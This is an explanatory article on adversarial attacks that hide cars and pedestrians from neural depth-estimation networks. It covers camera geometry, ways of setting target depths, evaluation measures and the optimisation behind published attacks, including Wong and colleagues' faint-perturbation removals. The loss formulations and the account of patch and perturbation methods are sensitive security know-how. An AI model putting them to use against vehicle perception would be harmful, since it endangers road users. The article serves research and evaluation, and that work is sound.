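# Concealment attacks on depth estimation: hiding objects by matching their predicted distance to the background

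## Depth maps and how an obstacle shows in them

A concealment attack on depth estimation is an attempt to make an object disappear from a depth map, an image-sized grid that stores an estimated distance for every pixel of a camera picture. The attacker changes the picture, or the scene in front of the camera, so that the software gives a car or a pedestrian the same distance as the road or wall around it, even though a person looking at the picture can still see the object.

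Vehicles and robots use depth maps to steer around obstacles, locate objects in three dimensions, and map a place while tracking their own position in it. Some sensors measure distance directly, but *APARATE* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a paper on printed attack patterns, describes their drawbacks. Lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) and radar return only sparse points, depth cameras have a short range, ultrasound is imprecise, and such devices tend to be too large and to use too much power for a small machine. Ordinary cameras are light and cheap. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reported that Tesla had built depth estimation from single images into Autopilot, and that Toyota and Huawei were investigating it.

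### Distance from two cameras and from one

Stereo matching gets depth from two cameras mounted side by side. Software looks for the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. That shift is the disparity, and it shrinks as distance grows:

disparity = baseline × focal length ÷ depth

The baseline is the spacing between the cameras. The focal length, expressed in pixels, sets the magnification. At 720 pixels, a board one metre wide spans 720 pixels from 1 m away and 72 pixels from 10 m. With the cameras half a metre apart, a point at 10 m shifts by 36 pixels between the two images, a point at 20 m by 18, and a point at 40 m by 9. Because the shift is inversely proportional to distance, a matching error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 30 cm at 10 m and by 4 or 5 m at 40 m. The distance follows from geometry if the software matches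 the right points, so an attack on a stereo system has to disrupt that matching.

Monocular depth estimation uses only one camera. A neural network trained on a large number of images predicts the whole depth map from a single picture. This problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data allow more than one answer. If the size and distance of everything in a scene grew by the same factor, the camera would record an identical image. At the same focal length, for example, a car 1.5 m tall and 10 m away is 108 pixels tall in the image, and so is a 15 cm model of it at 1 m. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, argue that this ambiguity makes the method inherently vulnerable, because the network has to rely on features such as colour, shadow and position in the frame, which correlate with distance in the training images but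 do not measure it.

van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, draw up a list of the cues that a single picture can offer, taken from research on human vision:

- Far objects on the ground sit higher in the picture, closer to the horizon.
- They look smaller.
- Near objects cover far ones, which gives their order but not their distance.
- Surface texture looks finer with distance, and parallel lines converge.
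- Shading shows changes of depth within a surface.
- Things in front of or behind the plane of focus blur, and things kilometres away turn pale and bluish.

For KITTI, a set of recordings from a car that much of this research uses, they expected only the first two to count for much. Image resolution is too low for fine texture or blur and the distances are too short for haze. Apparent size helps only where the network has picked up the true size of the thing, which is plausible for cars and less so for a fallen crate. (The one network they tested went mainly by vertical position.)

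A network also has to learn the scale from its training data. Some networks learn from distances measured with laser scanners or depth cameras. Others learn from stereo pairs and can predict depth in metres because the baseline is known, whereas training on video from one moving camera leaves the overall scale undetermined (Wong, Cicek and Soatto, 2020, *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*). Stereo-trained networks often output disparity even though they receive a single image. Software then converts the disparity to depth with the formula above, using the baseline and focal length of the cameras that recorded the training data.

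### A car on a flat road

The vertical-position cue comes down to one line of geometry. Take a camera 1.5 m above flat ground, facing straight ahead, with a focal length of 720 pixels. For a point on the road,

depth = focal length × camera height ÷ pixels below the horizon = 1080 ÷ pixels below the horizon

An empty road appears in the depth map as a smooth increase in distance from the bottom of the picture to the horizon, slow at first and then very fast.

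Suppose a car is on the road with its rear 10 m from the camera. The car is 1.5 m tall, the same height as the camera, so its roof line just touches the horizon. Its rear fills all 108 rows of pixels between the tyres and the horizon, and its depth is about 10 m in every row.

| Pixels below the horizon | Place on the car's rear | Depth of the car | Depth of the road beside it | Jump at the outline |
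|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | tyres | 10 m | 10 m | none |
| 54 | halfway up | 10 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| 27 | three quarters up | 10 m | 40 m | 30 m |
| 12 | just under the roof | 10 m | 90 m | 80 m |

The car stands out because it is nearer than what lies behind it, and because depth jumps at its outline. There is no jump at the tyres, where the car meets the road, but it is about a metre ten rows higher and grows without limit towards the roof. The pattern is simpler in disparity. With the half-metre baseline, the road's disparity falls linearly from 36 pixels beside the tyres to zero at the horizon, while the car's stays at 36 all the way up.

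Hiding the car is therefore harder than making it look farther away. The lower half of its rear hides only the road between 10 and 20 m from the camera, while the upper half hides everything from 20 m to the horizon. To restore the ramp, the network would have to predict 10 m at the tyres, 20 m halfway up, 40 m at three quarters of the car's height and a very large distance just under the roof. If the attacker made the network predict 20 m for the whole car, the prediction would match the road along only one row. Below that row, the car would appear farther away than the road beside it, like a hole in the ground. Above it, the car would still appear closer than the background, by 20 m at three quarters of its height.

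An object is easier to hide when the background behind it is all at one distance. *SAAM* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reports that objects in indoor scenes merged with their surroundings when the attack aimed for the surroundings' depth. For something hanging on or standing against a wall, a single target depth may be close enough. On a street, the background usually varies in distance, with road behind the lower part of a car and a hedge, a lorry or sky behind the upper part.

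The formula also assumes flat ground and a level camera. If braking tips the camera down by one degree, the whole scene moves up the image by about 13 pixels, and software that still used the old horizon would place a road point 20 m away at 26 m. Obstacles can also be missing from the map without an attack. To show an obstacle, a network has to find where it meets the ground, then find its outline, and fill in the region between. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street images, the network they studied missed both and returned flat road in their place.

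### Perturbations, patches and access

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, found by optimisation, that makes a network give a wrong output. The attacker measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, computes a small change to the pixels that would bring it closer, applies the change and repeats. Often the attacker also limits how much any pixel may change, so that people don't notice the perturbation. Most of the theory was developed for classification, where the network picks one label from a fixed list. A depth network gives a number for each pixel instead, so the attacker can aim for any depth map. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) defines the target as a chosen depth inside the object and the correct depth everywhere else. This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack only makes the error as large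 as possible, in either direction.

An adversarial patch gives up faintness and gains the physical world. It is a perturbation confined to a small area, usually bold to look at, which someone can print and stick onto a thing in the scene. In symbols,

attacked image = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ P

where I is the original image, P the patch, M the patch mask (one on the pixels that the patch covers, zero elsewhere), and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. All this says is that the patch replaces what was under it. The object mask is a different and larger set, namely all the pixels of the object. If the car in the example is 1.8 m wide, its rear covers about 14,000 pixels, and a patch on a ninth of that area, the proportion that Cheng and colleagues used, covers fewer than 1,600. To hide the car, those 1,600 pixels have to change the prediction at the other 12,400 too.

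A digital attack changes the pixels of a stored or transmitted image, so the attacker must control the data somewhere between the camera and the network. A physical attack changes the scene that the camera records, so its pattern has to survive printing, changing light, and a viewpoint the attacker does not choose. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) surveyed 94 attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* and regard physical attacks as the more realistic threat because they need no inside access to the system.

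Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's structure and learned parameters, and can compute directly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and must work from the outputs or build a stand-in network and hope that an attack that fools it also fools the original. The survey classes attacks that carry over from one network to another as grey-box, while Zhang and colleagues count them as black-box. The level of access matters when judging risk, because a white-box result shows that a weakness exists but not how easily an outsider could exploit it in a closed commercial system.

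### Blending, displacement, evasion and stealth

Papers in this field use "hide", "disappear" and "blend" rather freely, and the words cover at least four different results.

A concealment attack makes an object's predicted depth match that of its surroundings, so the object blends in and no longer appears separately in the depth map. It is not obvious how close the match must be or how to measure it.

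Displacement makes an object appear nearer or farther, whether or not its new depth matches its surroundings. Yamanaka and colleagues trained their patches towards fixed depths of 3 m and 150 m, regardless of what stood behind. Zhang and colleagues moved objects such as cars, for example from 20 m to 80 m. If the car in the example were moved to 80 m, the map would show a car-shaped region at that depth. The road beside the tyres would be at 10 m, and the two depths would match only in a thin strip below the roof. This may be as dangerous as concealment, since a vehicle whose depth map shows a clear road for 80 m will not brake. But the car's outline is still in the map, and a programme that checks for jumps in depth could detect it.

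Evading an object detector is different from hiding an object in a depth map. An ordinary detector draws a box in the colour image and labels it "car" or "person" without using a depth map. It can therefore label a car that is missing from the depth map, or miss one that the depth map shows. *APARATE* attacks only the depth network, and uses a standard detector to find the cars and people its patch should go on. Some three-dimensional detectors, however, take the depth map as their input. Cheng and colleagues tested one of these and found that a false depth can also make the detector miss the object.

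Stealth is how unremarkable the attacker's pattern looks to people, and it is independent of whether the pattern hides an object in the depth map. *SAAM*, by Guesmi and colleagues, uses "blending" for both: an object that merges with the background in the depth map, and a patch that passes for a painting on a wall. In the paper's own comparison of four patches, Yamanaka and colleagues' patch manipulates depth but is conspicuous, while Cheng and colleagues' patch manipulates depth and is disguised as rust or dirt. *APARATE* can hide objects but is not designed to look natural, and only *SAAM* is claimed to do both.

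Concealment became a stated aim of these attacks fairly late. Hu and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, degraded the whole depth map, roughly doubling a network's error on indoor scenes with a single-step attack. Attacks that altered single objects appeared in 2020, first from Zhang and colleagues and then from Wong and colleagues, who removed individual cars and pedestrians from the map with faint digital changes. Patches also appeared that year, in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, which used squares covering about 0.5 to 2 per cent of the image, and in the work of Yamanaka and colleagues, who used printed patterns. Cheng and colleagues aimed only to make their vehicle seem farther away. In 2023, *APARATE* and *SAAM* made an object's disappearance a stated goal for a physical patch, and *SSAP* (2024) kept that goal.

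## What counts as blending, and how it is measured

The target depth is what the depth map would look like if the car had blended into its surroundings. We need it to judge whether the car has blended in, and the attacker needs it because the optimisation pulls the prediction towards it. Published attacks set the target in four main ways, which give quite different results for the car on the flat road.

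### Choosing the target depth

The simplest target is a single depth for the whole object, equal to the depth of its surroundings. Guesmi and colleagues used this target for the indoor scenes in *SAAM*. For the car on the road, the background's disparity falls from 36 pixels at the tyres to zero at the horizon, and the best single value is 18 pixels, or 20 m. This value differs from the road's disparity by 9 pixels on average, half as much as the untouched car's does, but by 18 pixels at the tyres and the roof.

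Another option is to fill in the object from its edges. Wong and colleagues delete the depths inside the object mask and interpolate linearly between the predicted depths along its outline, leaving the rest of the clean prediction unchanged. Interpolating from left to right restores the road exactly, since the road on either side of the car has the right depth for each row. From bottom to top, the result depends on whether depth or disparity is interpolated. Suppose the depth map is capped at 80 m. Interpolating depth from 10 m at the tyres to 80 m at the roof gives 45 m halfway up, where the road is 20 m away. Interpolating disparity from 36 pixels to zero gives the correct 20 m.

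Interpolation also needs a clean outline. If the mask is slightly too small, the outline lies on the car, and the interpolation fills the area with the car's own depth. If a lorry 12 m away touches the car on one side and there is open road on the other, the filled area slopes from the lorry to the road, creating a surface that doesn't exist in the scene.

Two later papers vary this idea. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, divide the car and a ring around it into upper and lower parts, and pull the average depth of each part of the car towards that of the ring beside it. On the flat road, with the split halfway up, the targets are about 27 pixels (13 m) for the lower half and 9 pixels (40 m) for the upper. Because the optimisation compares averages, it can meet these targets while individual pixels within a half still have very different values.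 Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BadDepth*, use a depth-completion network, which fills gaps in a depth map from the values around them. As printed, however, their formula completes only the area around the object and leaves zeros inside it, so the map has a gap where the road should be.

The most direct target is the depth map predicted for the same scene without the object. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, paste pictures of cars into street scenes and use the depth map of the empty street as the target for their "Disappear" mode. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, photographed a scale model of a room without the object they wanted to hide. This target works whatever is behind the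 object, including a mixture of road, hedge and sky. The empty scene is easy to get in software or in a laboratory, but on a public road the traffic and the light change between photographs, and removing the car also removes its shadow. The empty map is also only a prediction, so an object that matches it is hidden from the network even if the network's estimate of the background distance was wrong.

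Finally, the attacker can aim for the farthest value the network can output. Guesmi and colleagues did this in other experiments in *SAAM*, and Zhao and colleagues did it with their shape-varying patches, in a mode called "Further". In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) aim for zero disparity, which the stereo formula converts to infinite distance, on a patch close to the cameras. This target suits an object with only sky behind it, such as a drone or an overhead sign. A car on the road would show up in the depth map as a car-shaped region much farther away than its surroundings.

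A car pushed to infinity leaves a hole in the depth map that differs from the road by 18 pixels of disparity on average, the same as the untouched car. The untouched car differs most from the background at the roof, whereas the car at infinity merges with the horizon there and differs from the road by 36 pixels at the tyres. Zhao, Huai and colleagues criticise earlier hiding attacks because an object pushed to infinity keeps a visible contour. The paper on shape-varying patches similarly distinguishes between a car that vanishes from the depth map and a map with a piece missing.

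| Target for the car | Disparity given to the car | Mean gap to the road | Largest jump at the car's sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched car) | 36 pixels | 18 pixels | 36 pixels, at the roof |
| Farthest value | 0 pixels | 18 pixels | 36 pixels, at the tyres |
| One constant | 18 pixels | 9 pixels | 18 pixels, at the tyres and roof |
| Two constants | 27 pixels below, 9 above | 4.5 pixels | 9 pixels, at the tyres, middle and roof |
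| Interpolation along each row | 36 falling to 0 pixels | none | none |
| Scene without the car | 36 falling to 0 pixels | none | none |

Interpolation and the empty scene agree here only because the road is flat and nothing else touches the car.

### Measures of deviation

For each pixel, let d be the clean prediction, d′ the prediction under attack and t the target, and let N be the number of pixels in whichever mask the average covers. The two commonest scores in work on patches are the mean deviation from the clean prediction and the share of pixels that changed by more than a threshold τ:

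E_d = Σ |d′ − d| ÷ N

R_a = (number of pixels with |d′ − d| > τ) ÷ N

Neither formula includes the target. A high E_d means that the attack changed the predicted depth by a large amount, and a high R_a means that it changed the prediction for most of the pixels, but both can be high whether or not the object's predicted depth matches the background's.

Both scores depend heavily on the mask they are averaged over. Guesmi and colleagues use the patch mask in *SAAM*, with a threshold of 0.1. In *APARATE*, they use the rectangle that an object detector draws around the car or person, with a threshold of 0.1 for near objects and 0.01 for far ones. If a patch covers a ninth of an object 10 m away and moves only its own pixels to 30 m, E_d over the patch mask is 20 m and R_a is 100 per cent. This looks like complete success, even though the rest of the object is still plainly there in the depth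 map. Over the object mask, E_d is 2.2 m and R_a is 11 per cent. A rectangle understates the attack's effect when the object doesn't fill it, as with a cyclist, because background pixels in the corners count as pixels that the attack failed to change.

Squared error penalises large deviations more heavily. In the work on shape-varying patches, Zhao and colleagues average it over the car mask in two versions:

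MSE_b = Σ (d′ − d)² ÷ N

MSE_t = Σ (d′ − t)² ÷ N

MSE_b also measures deviation (the b stands for "benign", the scene without the attack). MSE_t measures error relative to the target, so a small value is good for the attacker. *APARATE* reports a deviation error too, along with the share of affected pixels, using a threshold of 0.01. Its text describes this as the share of pixels whose depth the attack altered, but the printed formula subtracts the target instead of the clean prediction. Read literally, a high share would mean that most of the car's pixels had missed the target depth.

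Guo and colleagues use d1, a standard score for depth networks. It is the share of pixels where the predicted and reference depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25. They compute it in the attacked region and count a low value as success. This again measures how far the attack shifted the object's predicted depth, so a car predicted to be 80 m away scores just as well as one whose predicted depth matches the road.

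### Measures of distance from the target

The plainest test of blending is the mean target error over the object mask, Σ |d′ − t| ÷ N. Wong and colleagues use a relative version, the absolute relative error:

ARE = mean of |d′ − t| ÷ t

Dividing by the target depth makes an error of 1 m at 10 m count the same as an error of 5 m at 50 m. The formula has no object mask, so it averages the error over the whole picture. That is reasonable for an attack meant to change the whole scene, but it understates the failure of an attack meant to hide one car. A KITTI picture is about 1242 by 375 pixels, and the rear of the example car fills about 14,000 of them, or 3 per cent. If the car stays at 10 m when its target is 30 m, the relative error on those pixels is two thirds. If the rest of the map is perfect, the ARE is only 2 per cent, even though the attack has had no effect.

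Kusakabe and colleagues scale the target error by the gap that existed before the attack, and call the result the presence rate:

e = mean of |d′ − t| ÷ |d − t|

Here t is the depth of the background, and the average covers the object's surface. An untouched object scores 1 and one that has vanished scores 0. The score is easy to interpret when the object stands well in front of a wall, but it is undefined where the object touches its background. At the car's tyres, for example, the clean depth and the road's depth are both 10 m, so the formula divides by zero.

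Zhao and colleagues, in the stereo paper, come closest to measuring the outline itself. For every row of the image they average the depth in the ring around the car, and then count the car's pixels that lie too far from that average:

E_blend = (number of object pixels with |d′ − average depth of the ring in that row| > τ) ÷ N

The row-by-row comparison suits a road, whose depth changes from row to row. The paper reports coverage separately, as the share of object pixels that changed at all, which helps distinguish attacks that blend the car in from those that only disturb its depth. The measure's weakness is its threshold τ, which the paper sets at 20 without giving a unit. If the unit is metres, an unattacked object at 10 m would count as perfectly blended into a background at 30 m, because the 20 m gap doesn't exceed the threshold.

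In *SAAM*, Guesmi and colleagues use structural similarity (SSIM) to measure stealth rather than blending. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. They apply it to the patch and the natural picture from which they made it, so a high value means that the patch still looks like that picture. SSIM would measure blending only if someone applied it to two depth maps, the attacked one and the one without the object.

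### One object, three predictions

A small example shows how the two kinds of measure differ. An object stands 10 m from the camera, in front of a background at 30 m, and the target depth is 30 m for every pixel of the object. Prediction A puts the whole object at 80 m, and prediction B puts it at 29 m. Prediction C puts 90 per cent of the object's pixels at 30 m and the remaining 10 per cent, which form a rim, at 10 m.

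| Measure over the object mask | Untouched | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean deviation, E_d | 0 m | 70 m | 19 m | 18 m |
| Pixels changed by more than 1 m, R_a | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Squared deviation, MSE_b | 0 m² | 4,900 m² | 361 m² | 360 m² |
| Mean target error | 20 m | 50 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| Squared target error, MSE_t | 400 m² | 2,500 m² | 1 m² | 40 m² |
| Presence rate, e | 1 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
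| Depth jump at the outline | 20 m | 50 m | 1 m | 20 m |

Only B makes its object blend into the background. By mean deviation, A is by far the strongest attack, and R_a does not distinguish A from B. But A makes its object stand out more, since its presence rate of 2.5 means the object's predicted distance from its background is 2.5 times what it was before the attack. The measures that use the target rank B first and A last.

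The same thing happens in the published work on shape-varying patches, where the "Further" mode scores higher than the "Disappear" mode on every measure of deviation, even though only "Disappear" aims at concealment. An attack tuned to score high on E_d will therefore tend to make the object's predicted distance as large as possible.

C is harder to judge. Its mean target error is only 1 m worse than B's, and its squared deviation is practically the same, yet its outline is as sharp as that of the untouched object. On the rear of the example car, 10 per cent of the pixels would make a rim about three pixels wide, so anyone looking at the depth map would see an empty car-shaped frame. Squaring the target error helps somewhat, since an error of 20 m on a few pixels then counts far more than 1 m on all of them. But the result is the same whether the wrong pixels form a connected rim or are scattered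 over the surface, where a simple filter might remove them.

Ordinary tests of depth networks have a related weakness. In *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025) distorted correct depth maps in various ways and compared how common measures scored the distortions with how people judged them. The scores barely changed when smooth surfaces were made bumpy. They propose a measure that compares the directions in which parts of a surface face. They weren't studying attacks, but their result is another reason to distrust a single pixel-by-pixel average.

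### Disparity is not distance

The calculation above is in metres, but many attack papers report their scores in disparity, often rescaled so that 1 is the nearest point in the picture and 0 is the farthest. Such a score is easy to misread as a percentage of distance.

Suppose that normalised disparity equals 5 m divided by distance, so that it is 1 at 5 m and approaches zero far away. A fall in disparity of 0.55, from 0.60 to 0.05, moves an object from 8.3 m to 100 m, a twelvefold increase in distance. The same fall from 1.00 to 0.45 moves an object from 5 m to 11 m, which only slightly more than doubles the distance. A change of 0.55 in disparity therefore does not correspond to a 55 per cent change in distance, or to any other fixed change.

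Guesmi and colleagues make this mistake in *APARATE*. They read a mean error of 0.55 in normalised disparity as a change of about 55 per cent, so that, in their example, a car 20 m away would seem to be more than 31 m away. On the scale above, a car at 20 m has a disparity of 0.25, which can't fall by 0.55. They also treat a disparity of 0.5 as the midpoint of a 100 m range, and so call objects within 50 m "close", although 0.5 corresponds to 10 m on the same scale. The conversion depends on the nearest and farthest points of each picture. Even a reader who had both couldn't convert the average, because the same fall in disparity means a different change in distance at each pixel.

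The thresholds for R_a also have this problem. A near object whose disparity drops from 0.60 to 0.49 counts as affected when the threshold is 0.1, though its predicted distance has only increased from 8.3 m to 10.2 m. In the shape-varying patches paper, the printed formula for depth error divides by the clean depth, so it would give a ratio, but the results are in metres.

Errors in metres are easier to understand, but they have their own bias, towards the parts of the object with the most distant background. For the untouched car on the flat road, with the depth map capped at 80 m, the mean target error is about 21 m. The top eighth of the car's height accounts for roughly two fifths of that error, because the road behind the roof is far away. In disparity, the same strip accounts for less than a quarter. An attacker who wants a low error in metres will therefore concentrate on the upper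 part of the car, possibly at the expense of the lower part, where the road behind it is nearest. Reporting the error in both units, along with the maximum depth, would avoid most of these problems.

### What a sufficient test would report

The comparisons above suggest that a sufficient test of concealment would report the target error inside the object mask, the depth jump at the outline, the disturbance outside the mask, and whether an obstacle detector still responds. This list is not a published standard.

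The target error should cover the object's whole silhouette, using the empty scene as the target where available. If the test has to rely on interpolation, the report should state its direction and unit. It also helps to report the share of pixels that miss the target by more than a stated distance, because this separates B, which is slightly wrong everywhere, from C, which is badly wrong in one place.

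To check the outline, a tester can draw short lines across the object's edge and record the difference between the largest and smallest predicted depth along each one. Comparing neighbouring pixels is less reliable because depth networks often smear an edge over several pixels. The same lines in the empty scene give the baseline, since a kerb or wall corner may cause a jump even without the object. The results for A, B and C would be 50, 1 and 20 m. The nearest published equivalent is E_blend, from the stereo paper by Zhao and colleagues, but it counts pixels inside the object, so C's rim would have little effect on it.

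Disturbance outside the mask matters because an attack that hides a car but distorts the predicted depth of the road around it leaves another trace. Zhao, Li and colleagues want to change the car's depth without disturbing its surroundings, yet they average all five of their measures over the car mask. Guo and colleagues show depth maps in which the other areas look unaffected. A number would be better, such as the mean of |d′ − d| over all pixels outside the object, but in a large image even a large local change can have little effect on this average. A phantom obstacle the size of the example car elsewhere in the map, 20 m nearer than the surface behind it, would raise the average by only about 0.6 m. Reporting the area right around the object separately would be sensible.

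If software rescales each depth map by its own nearest point, hiding an object can change the values elsewhere in the picture. Suppose the hidden object was the nearest thing, at 5 m, and the next nearest is at 6 m. The normalised disparity of a stretch of road at 12 m then rises from 0.42 to 0.50, although its predicted distance hasn't changed. Both maps need the same scale before they are subtracted.

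No depth measure can show whether an obstacle detector still responds. C's rim, three pixels wide at 10 m, corresponds to a frame about 4 cm thick. One program may stop the vehicle for it, while another may discard it as noise. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a study of attacks through damaged camera lenses, shows one way to count such outcomes for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from a single camera. It reports a target loss rate, which includes cases where no prediction after the attack matches the intended object. If a matching prediction remains but at the wrong distance, the case counts towards a separate measure of depth shift. The same count would suit concealment attacks if the detector takes the attacked depth map as input.

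## Removing one object with faint changes across the image

In 2020, Wong and colleagues removed cars, cyclists and pedestrians from depth maps by making barely visible changes to the camera image. Their white-box, digital attack mainly targeted Monodepth2, which was trained on stereo pairs and was among the best networks for street scenes at the time.

### From the target map to the perturbation

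The attacker first builds the target map t by interpolating across the object from its contour. If x is the image, v the perturbation and f(x + v) the depth map that the network predicts for the altered image, the quantity to minimise is

ℓ = |f(x + v) − t| ÷ t

taken over all pixels. This is the same relative error (ARE) that Wong and colleagues use as their score, so the attack optimises exactly what the paper reports.

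The perturbation v starts at zero. At each step, the attacker runs the altered image through the network and computes the gradient of ℓ, the direction of small pixel changes that would increase the error fastest. The attacker then moves v a little in the opposite direction and clips any value beyond a bound ξ back to ξ. The largest bound in the experiments was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Wong and colleagues used 500 steps per frame, which needed about 12 seconds on a graphics card, nearly all of it for running the network.

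Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. At the attack's resolution of 640 by 192, an image has about 123,000 pixels, each with three colour values to adjust. The rear of the example car would cover only about 3,700 of those pixels.

Wong and colleagues compared their method with Dense Adversarial Generation, which other researchers had designed for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel as road, car and so on. That method pushes the prediction away from the original answer while pulling it towards the new one. In segmentation the two work together, because the network divides a total probability of 1 among the labels, and whatever "car" loses, the other labels gain. Distances have no fixed total. Suppose a pixel's clean depth is 10 m, its target is 20 m, and the attacker uses squared errors for both terms. For a predicted depth d, the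 quantity to minimise is then

(d − 20)² − (d − 10)² = 300 − 20d

This keeps falling as d grows, so the optimisation pushes the pixel's predicted depth past 20 m towards the farthest depth the network can output. The loss of Wong and colleagues only pulls the prediction towards the target, so its minimum is at the target. When they scaled the predicted depth of whole scenes by 5 or 10 per cent, the segmentation method consistently had the larger error at the same bound. Overshooting would matter even more when removing an object, because a car placed farther away than its background would appear as a car-shaped hole in the depth map.

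In a test of whether the changes were hard to see, 28 people viewed 40 pairs of images, 20 of which included an image perturbed at the largest bound. On average, each person spotted one of the 20. The perturbations in this test scaled or flipped the whole scene, and none removed an object.

### What remained of the object

The experiments used 200 KITTI street scenes, with object masks taken from hand-labelled outlines. For the removals, Wong and colleagues varied where in the image the attacker could change pixels.

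When the attack could change any part of the image, the object disappeared completely from the depth map in the examples shown, and the road ahead looked clear. The attack could also remove only some of the vehicles. In one scene, a truck and a car on the right vanished while the cars in the middle of the road remained. The perturbation was strongest on the object, but some of it was in the surroundings.

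With changes allowed only inside the object mask, one cyclist vanished entirely from the depth map, but in another case only the outer part of the person disappeared. With changes allowed only outside the mask, some parts of the object disappeared and others remained, even though none of the object's own pixels had changed.

All of this evidence consists of pictures. The paper gives no success rate for removal and no target error inside the mask in any of the three conditions, so we can't tell whether the whole-image attack removed the chosen object in nearly all of the 200 scenes or in a small share of them.

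There are figures for an easier task, which was to move every object of one category 5 or 10 per cent nearer or farther while leaving the rest of the scene alone:

| Category | Error for a 5% shift | Error for a 10% shift |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, vegetation | about 0.5% | about 1% |
| People, traffic signs | about 3% | about 6% |

If the attack had done nothing, the error for a 10 per cent shift would have been about 9 to 11 per cent, so an error of 6 per cent is not small. If the average covers just the pixels of the category, the attack moved people by between a third and a half of the intended distance, and vehicles by about nine tenths. Wong and colleagues don't explain the difference. People and signs may be harder to shift without disturbing what is next to them, because they are small and narrow, with a lot of outline for their area. The same ranking may not hold for removal, since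 the pictures include pedestrians who vanished completely.

### Cues outside the object

The removals from outside the mask show that the predicted depth of an object depends partly on pixels that don't belong to it. Wong and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the failures inside the mask, but that evidence is weaker because an attacker restricted to the example car couldn't change 97 per cent of the pixels in the picture, and the attack might fail for that reason alone.

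They also ask whether a billboard could make a car disappear. Their experiment does not answer this, because "outside the mask" includes the road right beside the car. They found some perturbation far from the object, but did not test an attack whose changes all had to be a minimum distance from it.

The area beside and below the car is important. In the conference version of their paper, van Dijk and de Croon extended their tests from one network to four, with different structures and training methods. They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into free lanes in other images, at up to three times the original distance. In one set, both the car's size and its position changed as they would in reality. In another, only the position changed, and all four networks still estimated the distance roughly correctly. In the last set, the car shrank but its point of contact with the road stayed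 fixed, and none of the networks predicted any change in distance.

They also examined which parts of a car MonoDepth, one of the four networks, needs. Removing the interior made little difference, because the network filled in the shape from its bottom and side edges. Without the bottom edge, only the sides remained in the depth map, as two thin objects. The bottom edge also had to be dark. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the mean distance error relative to a realistic shape below 10 per cent, while a white edge failed even though its contrast with the road was similar. In KITTI, nearly every car has a dark shadow under it. When van Dijk and de Croon painted shadows under the fridge and the dog that the network had missed, both appeared in the depth map.

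This may partly explain how changes outside the mask could affect the car, since the car's shadow falls on the road. A perturbation of five brightness steps can't erase the shadow, so the attack must disturb how the network processes that cue. Neither paper traced this effect inside a network.

Wong and colleagues found the same reliance on vertical position. They tried to make Monodepth2 predict an upside-down scene, but even at the largest bound the prediction was still about 15 per cent from the target, and parts of cars remained in the lower half of the map. When they turned the images themselves upside down, the network still predicted near surfaces at the bottom, where the sky now was. A network for indoor scenes, where layouts vary more, did not have this bias. On a street, the bias probably helps an attacker hide a car, because the target map has road where the network tends to predict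 road anyway.

Newer networks rely less on these few cues. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, a 2023 blog post, repeated the tests on DPT, a transformer (a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly). Contact with the ground still mattered, but apparent size also contributed, and DPT detected the fridge without a shadow. The reason may be the training data rather than the network's structure, since DPT had learned from more images, and more varied ones. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, reports that the MiDaS networks learned from 1.1 million images from many sources, whereas Monodepth2's training set had about 23,000 stereo pairs from one car. *DepthCues* (2024) turned such tests into a benchmark of six cues, including shadow, perspective and texture. None of these three works tested whether using more cues makes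 an object harder to hide.

### Moving objects, and transfer between networks

Zhang and colleagues, also in 2020, used similar gradient steps to push objects away from the camera. They set a target depth of 100 m for cars, pedestrians and riders less than 50 m away. They limited changes to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, about three times the limit used by Wong and colleagues. They tested four networks that differed in the part that extracts features from the image, and applied the perturbations computed for one network to the other three. The table gives the mean predicted depth of the objects for the method that moved them farthest.

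| Network | No attack | Attack computed on this network | Attack computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21 m | 72 m | 24–25 m |
| VGG-16 | 21 m | 76 m | 24–27 m |
| ResNet-50 | 21 m | 80 m | 27–36 m |
| ResNet-101 | 21 m | 57 m | 23–26 m |

Attacks with access to the network increased objects' predicted distance to between 3.5 and 3.8 times the original on three networks and 2.7 times on the fourth. They needed several steps, as a single-step attack reached only 24 to 31 m. In one image, the predicted distance of a car 11.4 m away could be set anywhere from 4.4 to 80.8 m.

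This displaces the car in depth, and a mean depth doesn't show whether its outline disappeared. But the control over a single car suggests that the same method could have matched its depth to the background's.

Little of the effect carried over to other networks, as the last column of the table shows. Wong and colleagues found the same when they scaled whole scenes, though they did not test transfer for removals. Perturbations computed for Monodepth2 did not work on PackNet, which has a different structure, or even on Monodepth, the predecessor of Monodepth2. Transfer between Monodepth and Monodepth2 became worse as the bound increased, possibly because a larger perturbation fits one network too closely.

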